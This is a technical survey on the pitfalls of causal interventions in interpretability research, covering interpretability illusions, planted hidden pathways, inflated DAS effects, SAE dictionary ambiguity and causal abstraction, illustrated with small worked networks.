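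This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one weight matrix in an MLP, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20–35 of GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening on one direction. The intervention almost completely failed when they removed the part of that direction that the output weights map to zero. Someone who only wants to change the model's answer may not mind, but a successful edit is not evidence that the layer stored the fact.

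### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu and colleagues deny that such directions are illusions. They argue that inputs move a layer's state along many directions, some of which may not affect the next layer. Even a direction that faithfully represents a variable can therefore have a part that doesn't affect the next layer. When they apply the test to the unit that actually carries the signal in the small network, the unit keeps only 20% of its effect.

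In the notation used here, that unit is b, and the output weights are (0, 2, 4). The component of b's direction along these weights is (0, 0.2, 0.4). Patching with this vector changes y by 0.8, compared with 4 when patching with b's full direction.

The 20% figure depends on using a vector shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but when the vector is rescaled to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, it changes y by the full 4. The test still doesn't work in the small network, because the misleading direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 has the same readable part after rescaling, so it passes too. With a single output number, the output can read only one direction. The test can distinguish more in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights read a 768-dimensional space.

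A further difficulty is that the verdict depends on which units we treat as real. We can describe the same three-unit network with three other perpendicular directions:

| Direction | Varies with x? | Affects y? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, −1)/√6 | Yes | No |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | Yes | Yes |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | No | Yes |

Now the misleading direction looks like the one that carries the signal, and the other two look like a and c. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this for their example. They reply that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's units with the state that bypasses the MLP, and there is good evidence that different components of a model do different kinds of work.

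Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and they think a patch that switches only 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything. Their own search switched about the same share of answers in the MLP, and 70% in the full state. They also argue that the gap measure can mislead, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so three patches that each remove half the gap would change the answer.

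Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on recalling facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. The trivial hypothesis that the patched model gives the source's answer fits such results perfectly. Makelov and colleagues write in the published version of their paper that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who led the work that introduced DAS, co-wrote both this version and Wu and colleagues' reply.

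The comparison with the whole MLP still holds despite these objections. Patching one direction removed 46.7% of the gap, but patching the entire MLP widened it by 8%. If the direction is a real feature, something else in the MLP must cancel it in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it implausible that strong features would cancel almost exactly in so many layers.

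### When leaving the natural range matters

No input gives the three-unit network the state (0, −1, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how often edits produce unnatural states and when this undermines a conclusion. Simple geometry suggests that edits often produce such states. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from zero and so outside the disc. A similar problem arises for almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In the paper's experiments, three common methods also produced states that departed from the natural ones: adding a difference of averages, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS.

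A departure can be harmless. For example, changing a to +1 when x = −1 gives the unnatural state (1, −1, 0), but the output stays the same. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim. How an edit changes the output may not matter if the claim is only that the edit controls the output, but it does matter if the claim is that the model uses the feature.

The paper gives a small example of a harmful departure. A state (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) feeds three units, which cannot go below zero:

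- p = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- q = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- r = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if p + q + r is above zero, and B otherwise. There are two natural states for each answer. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to either B state changes the answer to A:

| State | p | q | r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
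| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but one works only through r, which is inactive on every natural input. Moving that edited state to the nearest point between the two natural A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer returns to B. The paper takes this to confirm that the edit worked by leaving the natural range. But no input produces that halfway state either, so the activity of r is better evidence that the edit worked this way.

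An edit can also have side effects only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network with a third answer, C, the edited state gives A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Without the edit, the network never gives C when the context value is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

One remedy is to train DAS to keep patched states close to the average natural state with the intended values. In an artificial task with ten classes, training for closeness alone reduced the measured distance to natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while the score stayed above 99%. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small distance penalty also reduced the distance without lowering the score. However, the method reduces harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and a shorter distance does not rule out every hidden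 route.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In a real model, nobody knows which successful edits work through the wrong mechanism, so it is hard to tell whether a warning sign is reliable. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

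Each pathway had 24 units in a layer after the edited one. A unit's activity was max(0, u·z − t), where z is the incoming state, u is a direction and t is a threshold just above the largest value of u·z on any test prompt. The units were therefore inactive on these prompts and did not change the model's answers, but an edit could raise u·z above t and activate them.

Liu and Chen then made 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, some of which had no pathways. They switched the pathways off to see which successes depended on them. If an edit had produced the predicted answer but the answer changed back with the pathways off, they classed the edit as a wrong-mechanism success.

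#### Why distance is a poor warning

Distance from natural states did not distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. On the he-or-she task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.21 means that a wrong-mechanism success was farther from natural states than a genuine one only 21% of the time. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task.

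The three-unit network shows how this can happen. Patching b gives (−1, 1, 0), which is 2 away from the nearest natural state, while the misleading patch gives (0, −1, 1), which is only 1.41 away. Liu and Chen suggest a similar explanation for their results, that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. Distance was a better guide when they included failed edits, but researchers mainly need to know which successful edits to trust.

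#### A test further along the network

Their alternative, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens after the edit. They record the range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the edited run, forcing each neuron to stay within its range, and calculate

contribution = (margin before − margin after) / typical natural margin

The margin is the gap between the two answers' scores, and negative contributions count as zero. If most of the margin disappears, the decision depended on activity outside the natural range.

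The simplest version of the test restricts only neurons that are normally silent. In the three-unit network, it would hold c at zero, which would lower the output of the misleading patch from 2 to −2 and leave the patch on b unaffected. Restricting b as well would invalidate the test, because b is always +1 when y = 2, so the restriction itself would produce the answer. The same could happen in a large model if a neuron's ranges for the two answers barely overlapped.

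Liu and Chen planted four kinds of pathway. Three of them were a pathway made of new units, one that drove a single existing neuron, and one that drove 64 neurons. When they restricted every later neuron to its range, the test scored 0.82–1.00 on these three kinds in all four models. That is partly by design, since the test detects individual neurons being pushed outside their ranges, and these pathways do that.

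The remaining kind of intervention drove 128 neurons but kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual. On this kind, the test scored only 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it scored 0.94 on is-or-are and 0.54 on he-or-she. Moving the later activity towards nearby natural patterns before restricting it raised the scores to 0.73–0.85 in the Pythia models and to 0.85 for Qwen on is-or-are, but Qwen's score on he-or-she was still only 0.48.

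#### What DAS found

DAS often used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the he-or-she task with one of the three easily detected kinds of pathway present, the planted pathways supplied more than half the margin in 81–100% of its successes. On the is-or-are task, where the natural signal is stronger, this happened in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen.

They also trained a restricted version of DAS that could use neither the main directions along which natural states vary nor the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. In GPT-2, this version still succeeded on 12–26% of he-or-she examples, and it always worked mainly through a planted pathway.

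Penalizing unusual activity in later layers helped ordinary DAS in GPT-2. On the he-or-she task, the share of successes relying mainly on the easily detected pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, which succeeded less often and still relied mainly on these pathways in at least 92% of its successes.

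#### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods, including ordinary DAS, depended on out-of-range activity for more than a typical natural margin, and in Qwen none did.

Liu and Chen also found no sign of hidden pathways when they used restricted DAS in Pythia-6.9B. When the method could not use the largest direction of variation or the ordinary DAS direction, it succeeded on 24–33% of examples, and none of these 2,232 successes failed the test. The genuine signal was probably spread over more directions than they excluded.

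The exception was restricted DAS in Qwen. On is-or-are, 49 of 154 successes depended on out-of-range activity when Liu and Chen excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 did when they excluded four. All of these cases came from edits at the final token and involved neurons that are normally active but had been driven too far. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm the cause without a planted pathway, and because later layers may respond to the restrictions in ways that exaggerate the effect.

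The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only some kinds of pathway. With planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of successes that came through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. The test also covered only MLP neurons at the final position, so it could miss routes through attention or other positions.

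### When a part has more effect than the whole

Training can inflate an effect even without a hidden pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, start from the puzzling published finding that patching a learned part of a state often changes the output more than patching the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

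The proposed explanation relies on a first-order approximation, in which the network's output is a weighted sum of the state. The effects of perpendicular parts of the state then add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

Suppose the output weights are w = (3, −1), and the source's state differs from the target's by Δ = (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the output by 3 − 1 = 2, while patching only the first coordinate changes it by 3. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

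½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|) = ½(2 + √10 · √2) ≈ 3.24

The direction that achieves this lies halfway between w and Δ, at about (0.97, 0.23).

| Patch | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 1) | 2 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Best direction | (1.17, 0.28) | 3.24 |
| Direction perpendicular to it | (−0.17, 0.72) | −1.24 |

The best direction leaves out most of the second coordinate, which lowers the output. It also moves the first coordinate by 1.17, although the two inputs differ there by only 1. Neither change means the direction isolates a variable more cleanly.

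The usual DAS training favours such directions because its loss, −log p, keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even after the model's answer has changed. In the three-unit network, the best direction is about (0.44, 0.71, 0.55). Patching along it from x = +1 into x = −1 raises the output from −2 to 6.3, although the network's only natural outputs are 2 and −2.

To test whether the training objective inflates the effects found by distributed alignment search (DAS), Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only that objective. They patched the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Across 14 models and up to 90 tasks, ordinary DAS exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and its median effect in each model was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large. They then trained DAS from the same random starting directions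 to match the effect of replacing the input, using a squared-error loss. The median result was within 3% of that effect, so most of the excess came from the objective.

Patching part of a state could also have a stronger effect than patching the whole state if the rest of the state contains a second feature that pushes the output the other way. The subject noun could be such a feature, because some sentence pairs differed in both the noun and whether it was singular or plural. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only singular to plural or back, DAS still had a larger effect than whole-state patching in all 84 cases, so the change of noun did not explain the difference.

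Ordinary DAS also had a larger effect than whole-state patching inside the network, at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film after reading the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At the verb in layer 10, patching the whole state moved the judgement 9% as far as changing the whole input did, while patching only the DAS direction moved it 86% as far.

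Much of the excess in that example came from attention. The learned direction made the final word attend more to the verb, which amplified whatever the verb's position passed on. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their original values, 89% of the direction's effect disappeared. Across all the locations they tested, fixing the weights removed 58% of the excess but only about 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

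The choice of target also matters inside the network. When DAS was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input, its effect still usually exceeded that of replacing the whole state at the same location, by a median of 9% of the input's effect. When it was trained to match the whole state's effect instead, its effect was close to that target. This confirms that the size of a learned effect depends on the training target, but a direction with an effect of the right size can still be the wrong direction.

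### Checks and their blind spots

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the effect of patching the whole state at the same location. Because other regions of the sentence can suppress a location's effect, they also patch it together with another region and use the larger of the two effects. Their full check, including a run with attention held fixed, requires at most five patched runs per pair of inputs and no further training.

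Comparing sizes can expose an inflated effect, but it can miss a hidden route, as three directions in the three-unit network show:

| Direction | Change in y (whole state: 4) | c after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| b | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 4 | 1 |
| (0.44, 0.71, 0.55) | 8.3 | 1.3 |

The misleading direction in the middle row has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so comparing those two effects does not reveal the problem. The activity of c does, and so would patching a and c together, which has no effect. A researcher should therefore patch the whole component that contains the direction as well as the full state. A larger effect than the whole state's does not prove that a direction works through a hidden route. The GPT-2 direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful removed 140.7% of the gap, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

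Checking for silent or out-of-range units requires access to the layers after the edit, and it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Rejecting every unusual combination would also rule out some edits that work by the route the network normally uses. One such edit, patching b alone, gives (−1, 1, 0), which no input produces.

Testing on new inputs catches directions that only fit a few training pairs, but an intervention that works through a hidden route can succeed on new inputs too, as the one on the MLP direction in GPT-2 did. Varying the context may reveal side effects that the original prompts did not trigger, but nobody can test every context.

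Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the full state between layers, because no earlier component can bypass an edit there at the same position. This avoids the problem they found in the MLP but doesn't rule out hidden pathways in later layers. Liu and Chen edited this kind of state, and the pathways they planted came after it.

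## Whether the evidence singles out one feature

An experiment can pass every check for hidden routes and inflated effects and still not show which feature caused the behaviour. The effect is real, but the results are consistent with several features, or several accounts of how the network works. Identification is the problem of whether the evidence is enough to choose between them.

### Estimands and equivalence classes

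An estimand is the quantity that would answer a researcher's question if someone could compute it exactly. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that researchers cannot distinguish using the available evidence. Joshi and colleagues borrow both terms from causal inference. The evidence identifies an estimand if every hypothesis in the class gives it the same value.

Suppose a researcher studies the three-unit network (a = b = x and c = 0 on natural inputs) without knowing its formula, and assumes only that y = pa + qb + rc. The researcher has recorded ordinary runs and has patched along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which moves a and b together. The results fit any weights for which p + q = 2, including these:

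| Hypothesis | Change in y when a and b both go from +1 to −1 | Change in y when only b goes from +1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 2a | −4 | 0 |
| y = a + b | −4 | −2 |
| y = 2b | −4 | −4 |
| y = 2b + 4c | −4 | −4 |

The evidence identifies the joint effect of a and b but not the effect of b alone. More runs of the same two kinds would not separate their effects, but overwriting b alone would. The output then falls by 4, so q must be 2 and p must be 0. The weight r would still be unknown because nobody has changed c, but r does not matter for a question about natural inputs.

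Even a researcher who can read every weight of a real network has to choose which variables to describe it with, and the weights do not determine that choice.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Choosing variables with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) means choosing a dictionary, and accurate reconstruction cannot show which dictionary is right. Joshi and colleagues point out that if one autoencoder has separate features for speech and music, another can blend the two and undo the blend when it reconstructs the state, with exactly the same error. Among dictionaries with equal error, the sparsity penalty favours the one that describes the state with the smallest coefficients, which may not be the one the network uses.

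In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small sparse autoencoder (SAE) might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length 1, the small SAE describes a blue square with two coefficients of 1, for a total of 2. The large SAE needs only one coefficient of √2 (about 1.41), so the sparsity penalty on this total is smaller for the combined feature.

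Now suppose the network names the colour of the object and ignores its shape. Removing "blue square" changes the answer, and so does removing "blue". Both experiments are sound, but they identify different features as the cause. By the proportionality criterion, "blue" is the better candidate, because the shape made no difference. A researcher with only the larger dictionary could discover this by comparing "blue square" with "blue circle" and "blue triangle", but the first experiment would give them no reason to make that comparison.

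Leask and colleagues found both missing and combined features. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in the smallest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites the same work for a figure of about a third, but the share for this pair is higher.

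The unmatched features mostly carried new information, since adding them to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. When the phrase appeared, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. If "make sure" mattered for some behaviour, a researcher using the smaller SAE would have no feature for the phrase and might attribute the behaviour to a feature that partly overlapped with it.

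Leask and colleagues looked for combinations by training a further SAE on the 49,152 directions of a larger dictionary. It represented each direction as a sum of about four parts from a list of 2,304. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

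These parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the larger dictionary's directions. "Einstein" may therefore include something the parts leave out, and the result does not show that the parts are the true units. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. That is reasonable for a claim about the effect of editing a given direction, because the effect does not depend on which dictionary supplied the direction. But a claim that the model itself uses the direction as a unit needs a reason to prefer that dictionary.

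### One edit that moves several concepts

Even with the dictionary fixed, an edit to one feature can change more than the concept in its label. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on artificial English sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on the states of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Judged by correlation, most features tracked a single concept, although each concept was spread over roughly ten features.

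For each value of a concept, such as "past tense" or "science", Mueller and colleagues then set the feature that correlated best with that value to five times its highest normal activation. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back so that it could not explain the results. They used probes on the last layer to measure how much this intervention affected each concept.

Steering raised the intended concept but also changed unrelated ones. Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity by dividing the change in the intended value by the sum of the changes in all unrelated values. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the SAEs and models, so the total unrelated change exceeded the intended one. Because the score sums the unrelated changes, it makes the problem look worse than it is for any single pair of concepts. With eight unrelated values and a score of 0.5, each unrelated value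 would change only a quarter as much as the intended one on average.

To test whether such side effects come from features interfering with each other inside the network, Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once. The result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, which accounted for at least 98% of the variation. Features whose effects add in this way can still be unselective. Suppose feature f raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, while g raises sentiment by 1 and tense by 2. Steering both raises each concept by 3, with no interaction, but each feature still affects both concepts.

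Side effects make a causal claim ambiguous when the behaviour could depend on either the intended concept or the side effect. If steering a "science" feature makes the model's writing more formal but also makes the passive voice more likely, the passive voice may be responsible for the formality. Steering a second feature to cancel the side effect can help test this. In the example with f and g, steering f by 1 and g by −0.5 leaves tense unchanged and raises sentiment by 1.5. If the behaviour still changes, the change in tense is not necessary for it. Mueller and colleagues did not try this test, and it would work only while the effects add.

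Their steering was far stronger than anything in ordinary runs, and they measured concepts with probes instead of reading the model's text. Gentler edits might be more selective. But the correlations had not predicted the side effects, and a researcher who measured only the intended concept would have missed them.

### What a causal abstraction is

Researchers who explain a whole computation, and not just one feature, must also choose how to map the steps of an algorithm onto parts of the network. In one task with four objects, for example, the answer is "true" if the first pair and the second pair both match or both don't. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To claim that a network implements this algorithm, a researcher must specify which part of its internal state corresponds to "the first pair matches".

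Causal abstraction is the theory of when a map from a network to an algorithm is correct. A researcher can edit the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the edit first, make it in the algorithm and run the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if these two procedures always agree. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a map, and its usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, measures how often the two procedures agree.

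DAS normally considers only rotations of the internal state, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map that someone can reverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom the test excludes almost nothing. Their theorem says that any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, for edits built from values that occur on real inputs, if five assumptions hold:

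1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts of finite length are.
2. Different inputs produce different internal states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one place to spare in each layer.
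5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm in ordinary runs.

The last assumption means that "any algorithm" covers only algorithms for the given task. The network implements all of those algorithms at once, including ones that work in entirely different ways.

An example with four inputs, numbered 1 to 4, illustrates the idea of the proof. The map recodes the internal state for input k as the pair (k, k), where the first number stands for the algorithm's variable and the second for everything else. Each number identifies the input, so either one is enough to calculate the value the variable should have.

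Patching the variable from input 3 into a run on input 2 gives (3, 2), a pair that no input produces. The map has to turn this pair back into an internal state before the run can continue, and its designer can choose which one. The designer works out what the algorithm would answer after the same patch and picks an unused state that makes the network give that answer. Only 4 of the 16 possible pairs occur naturally, so the designer does this for the other 12, and the network passes every test.

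Sutter and colleagues extend this to countably many inputs and to several layers. Unused states are always available, because the inputs reach only countably many states, while uncountably many states produce each answer. Success depends on states that never occur in ordinary runs, as with the misleading patches that switch on silent units.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

Because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. On the task with two pairs, they reached more than 80% accuracy in a small network whose weights were still random. They also used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, where the task was to complete a sentence with the right name. The algorithm's variable represented the order in which the names appeared, and the scores were close to 100% in randomly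 initialised models of every size.

The theorem does not predict these results, because an untrained network does not solve the task. Ordinary runs gave wrong answers, but patched runs passed through the map, which had learned enough to supply the right ones. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% from the start. A high score from such a map is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything, let alone a particular algorithm.

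The training failed for another algorithm for the task with two pairs. This algorithm copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, and no map scored much above 50% for it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their maps were too simple, since the state seemed to contain the first object.

### What a restriction on maps assumes

Researchers can rule out complicated maps, but doing so requires an assumption about how networks store information, because they can then find only what the remaining maps can express.

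| Maps allowed | Assumption about storage | When the restriction causes a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out units | Each variable has its own units | The network mixes variables across units |
| Linear maps, such as rotations | Each variable has its own linear subspace | Two variables share a subspace and differ in some other way |
| Any reversible map | None | Never, but almost any algorithm then fits |

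Some evidence favours linear maps. In the experiments on names, their scores rose as the model learned the task and approached 100% only once training was complete, as we would expect if the scores measure something the model has learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did in ordinary runs, so they too may have supplied part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps on this evidence but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

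Some features are known not to have a linear subspace of their own. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store each symbol as a direction and its position as the length of the vector. If a symbol occurs twice, both copies lie on the same line, so no linear subspace belongs to one position alone. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a less serious problem because a circle fits inside a two-dimensional subspace, and a linear map can find that subspace if the researcher allows two dimensions.

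Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Most searches have used linear maps, so this is weaker support for linear storage than it may seem. Restricting the search to linear maps also does not guarantee a single answer, since Yu and colleagues found a range of truth directions in Qwen using linear edits.

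### Does every successful map explain?

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction differently, by separating implementation from explanation. They start from an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost any object implements almost any computation. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the mapping to respect cause and effect, but the theorem shows that this requirement is not enough.

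On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some permitted class of maps. They would permit every reversible map, because an experimenter can use even a contrived one to control the system. For every "what if" question about the algorithm, the map specifies an edit to the network that gives the matching answer.

Two circuits can perform the task with two pairs. The first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The second computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, and then outputs D₂. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches, but checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal recovers this. A reversible map therefore turns the second circuit into the first.

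Under the map, some edits that are simple in the first circuit are complicated in the second. In the first circuit, setting "the first pair matches" to false means changing one value. In the second, the experimenter must set D₁ to false and also replace the rule for D₂ with "true if the second pair does not match". Many people would deny that the second circuit works like the first. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this reaction to a sense that the first algorithm would explain the second circuit poorly, even though the control it offers is real.

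They argue that a good explanation also predicts what happens beyond the cases already studied. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the results, the child should also manage with arrows that point up or down, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. Similarly, a map should carry over to new cases if it relies on how the network actually works, but there is no reason to expect this of a map fitted case by case.

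Sutter and colleagues' results give this idea some support. The complex map had low accuracy on test sentences containing names that had not appeared in training. On the names task, however, the contrived maps were easy enough to train and also worked on new sentences with familiar names, so Geiger, Harding and Icard describe only part of the evidence when they say that such maps were strikingly hard to find. The test has to change the inputs in a way that matters, and holding back a random share of the data does not do that.

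Passing such a test is not conclusive either, because a hidden route like the one in GPT-2's MLP can also work on new inputs.

### Two proposals for stating claims

In 2026, two groups proposed that researchers should say how much their evidence leaves undecided. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state, for every claim, the estimand, the class of interventions behind it and the equivalence class that remains. For the three-unit network, a researcher who has overwritten a and b separately could report that the estimand is the effect of b with a and c fixed. The interventions would be changes to a and b, and the remaining class would contain every formula of the form y = 2b + rc.

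How small the class needs to be depends on the purpose, and Joshi and colleagues give examples. Sorting inputs into two kinds requires only a description that keeps the kinds linearly separable. Steering requires the right subspace, but any axes within it will do. Editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual elements.

The class can also shrink if the training data vary in the right way. Joshi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on the differences between pairs of inputs. In theory, these SAEs recover the concepts that vary across the pairs, up to their order and scale. The method cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together, so the researcher knows in advance to add pairs in which one changes without the other.

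Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. Researchers should also list their assumptions in a numbered section of the main text and discuss how their conclusions would change if the key ones failed. For at least one assumption, they should test it, analyse what would follow if it were false, or say what finding would count against it. One assumption for patching is that the edit does not activate a route that is normally inactive. The assumptions for SAEs include that the dictionary matches the model's own features and that those features do not divide further.

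Their slogan is "validation is not identification". A high patching score or a clear label shows that a result fits one explanation, but identification also requires a reason to reject the others. The two proposals complement each other because each assumption removes explanations from the equivalence class. Assuming linear storage, for instance, removes every explanation that needs a non-linear map. Readers can more easily see what remains undecided in Joshi and colleagues' format, and what a critic should attack in Lin and Liu's.

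Lin and Liu also audited 10 well-known papers. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though 6 partly discussed them. Eight of the papers relied fully or partly on a validation score where the causal claim needed an argument for identification. None of the 30 papers in a larger audit had a section on these assumptions either.

The larger audit is weaker than its size suggests. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not tell whether the main text contained a particular section. Lin and Liu nevertheless treat 0 out of 30 as their most robust finding. The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how they settled disagreements.

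The 10 papers were coded more thoroughly, but by a single coder, and both samples were chosen deliberately rather than at random. The audits show that some prominent papers lack a dedicated section, which is unsurprising in a field without that convention, but they do not show how often researchers in the field leave their assumptions unstated.

### Is success in use enough?

Some researchers doubt that identifying the exact feature is worth the effort. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues take the pragmatic view that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would advance a larger goal, and judge their methods by the results. On this view, if a probe catches dangerous outputs, it does not matter whether it reads the model's "true" feature. The view has good support, since measures such as reconstruction error and label scores have often failed to show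 whether a method found anything real.

A change of inputs is a fair test of the pragmatic view. Suppose three researchers build a monitor for the three-unit network, and each uses a different hypothesis from the equivalence class. On natural inputs, all three monitors are perfect. Then a new kind of input makes a = +1 and b = −1, with c still 0:

| Monitor | Prediction on the new input | Actual output |
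|---|---|---|
| 2a | 2 | −2 |
| a + b | 0 | −2 |
| 2b | −2 | −2 |

No one could have distinguished the three monitors by their past success. Joshi and colleagues cite similar failures in real models, such as SAE probes that lost accuracy on new kinds of data and edited facts that reverted when someone rephrased the question. These failures show that success on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee success on others, but they don't show that a better-identified feature would have kept working, because the assumptions behind an identification result can also fail on new inputs.

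A pragmatist can reply that the remedy is to test on the new inputs too. Joshi and colleagues answer that such tests help because they rule out rival explanations, which is what identification requires. The two sides could then run many of the same experiments, but they would still differ over inputs that nobody has collected yet. A researcher who knows the equivalence class can look for inputs on which its members make different predictions, such as those that separate a from b, while someone who knows only the past success rate has to guess which changes will matter. The pragmatist is right that nobody needs to choose between the members if they all make the same predictions on every input a monitor will ever receive.
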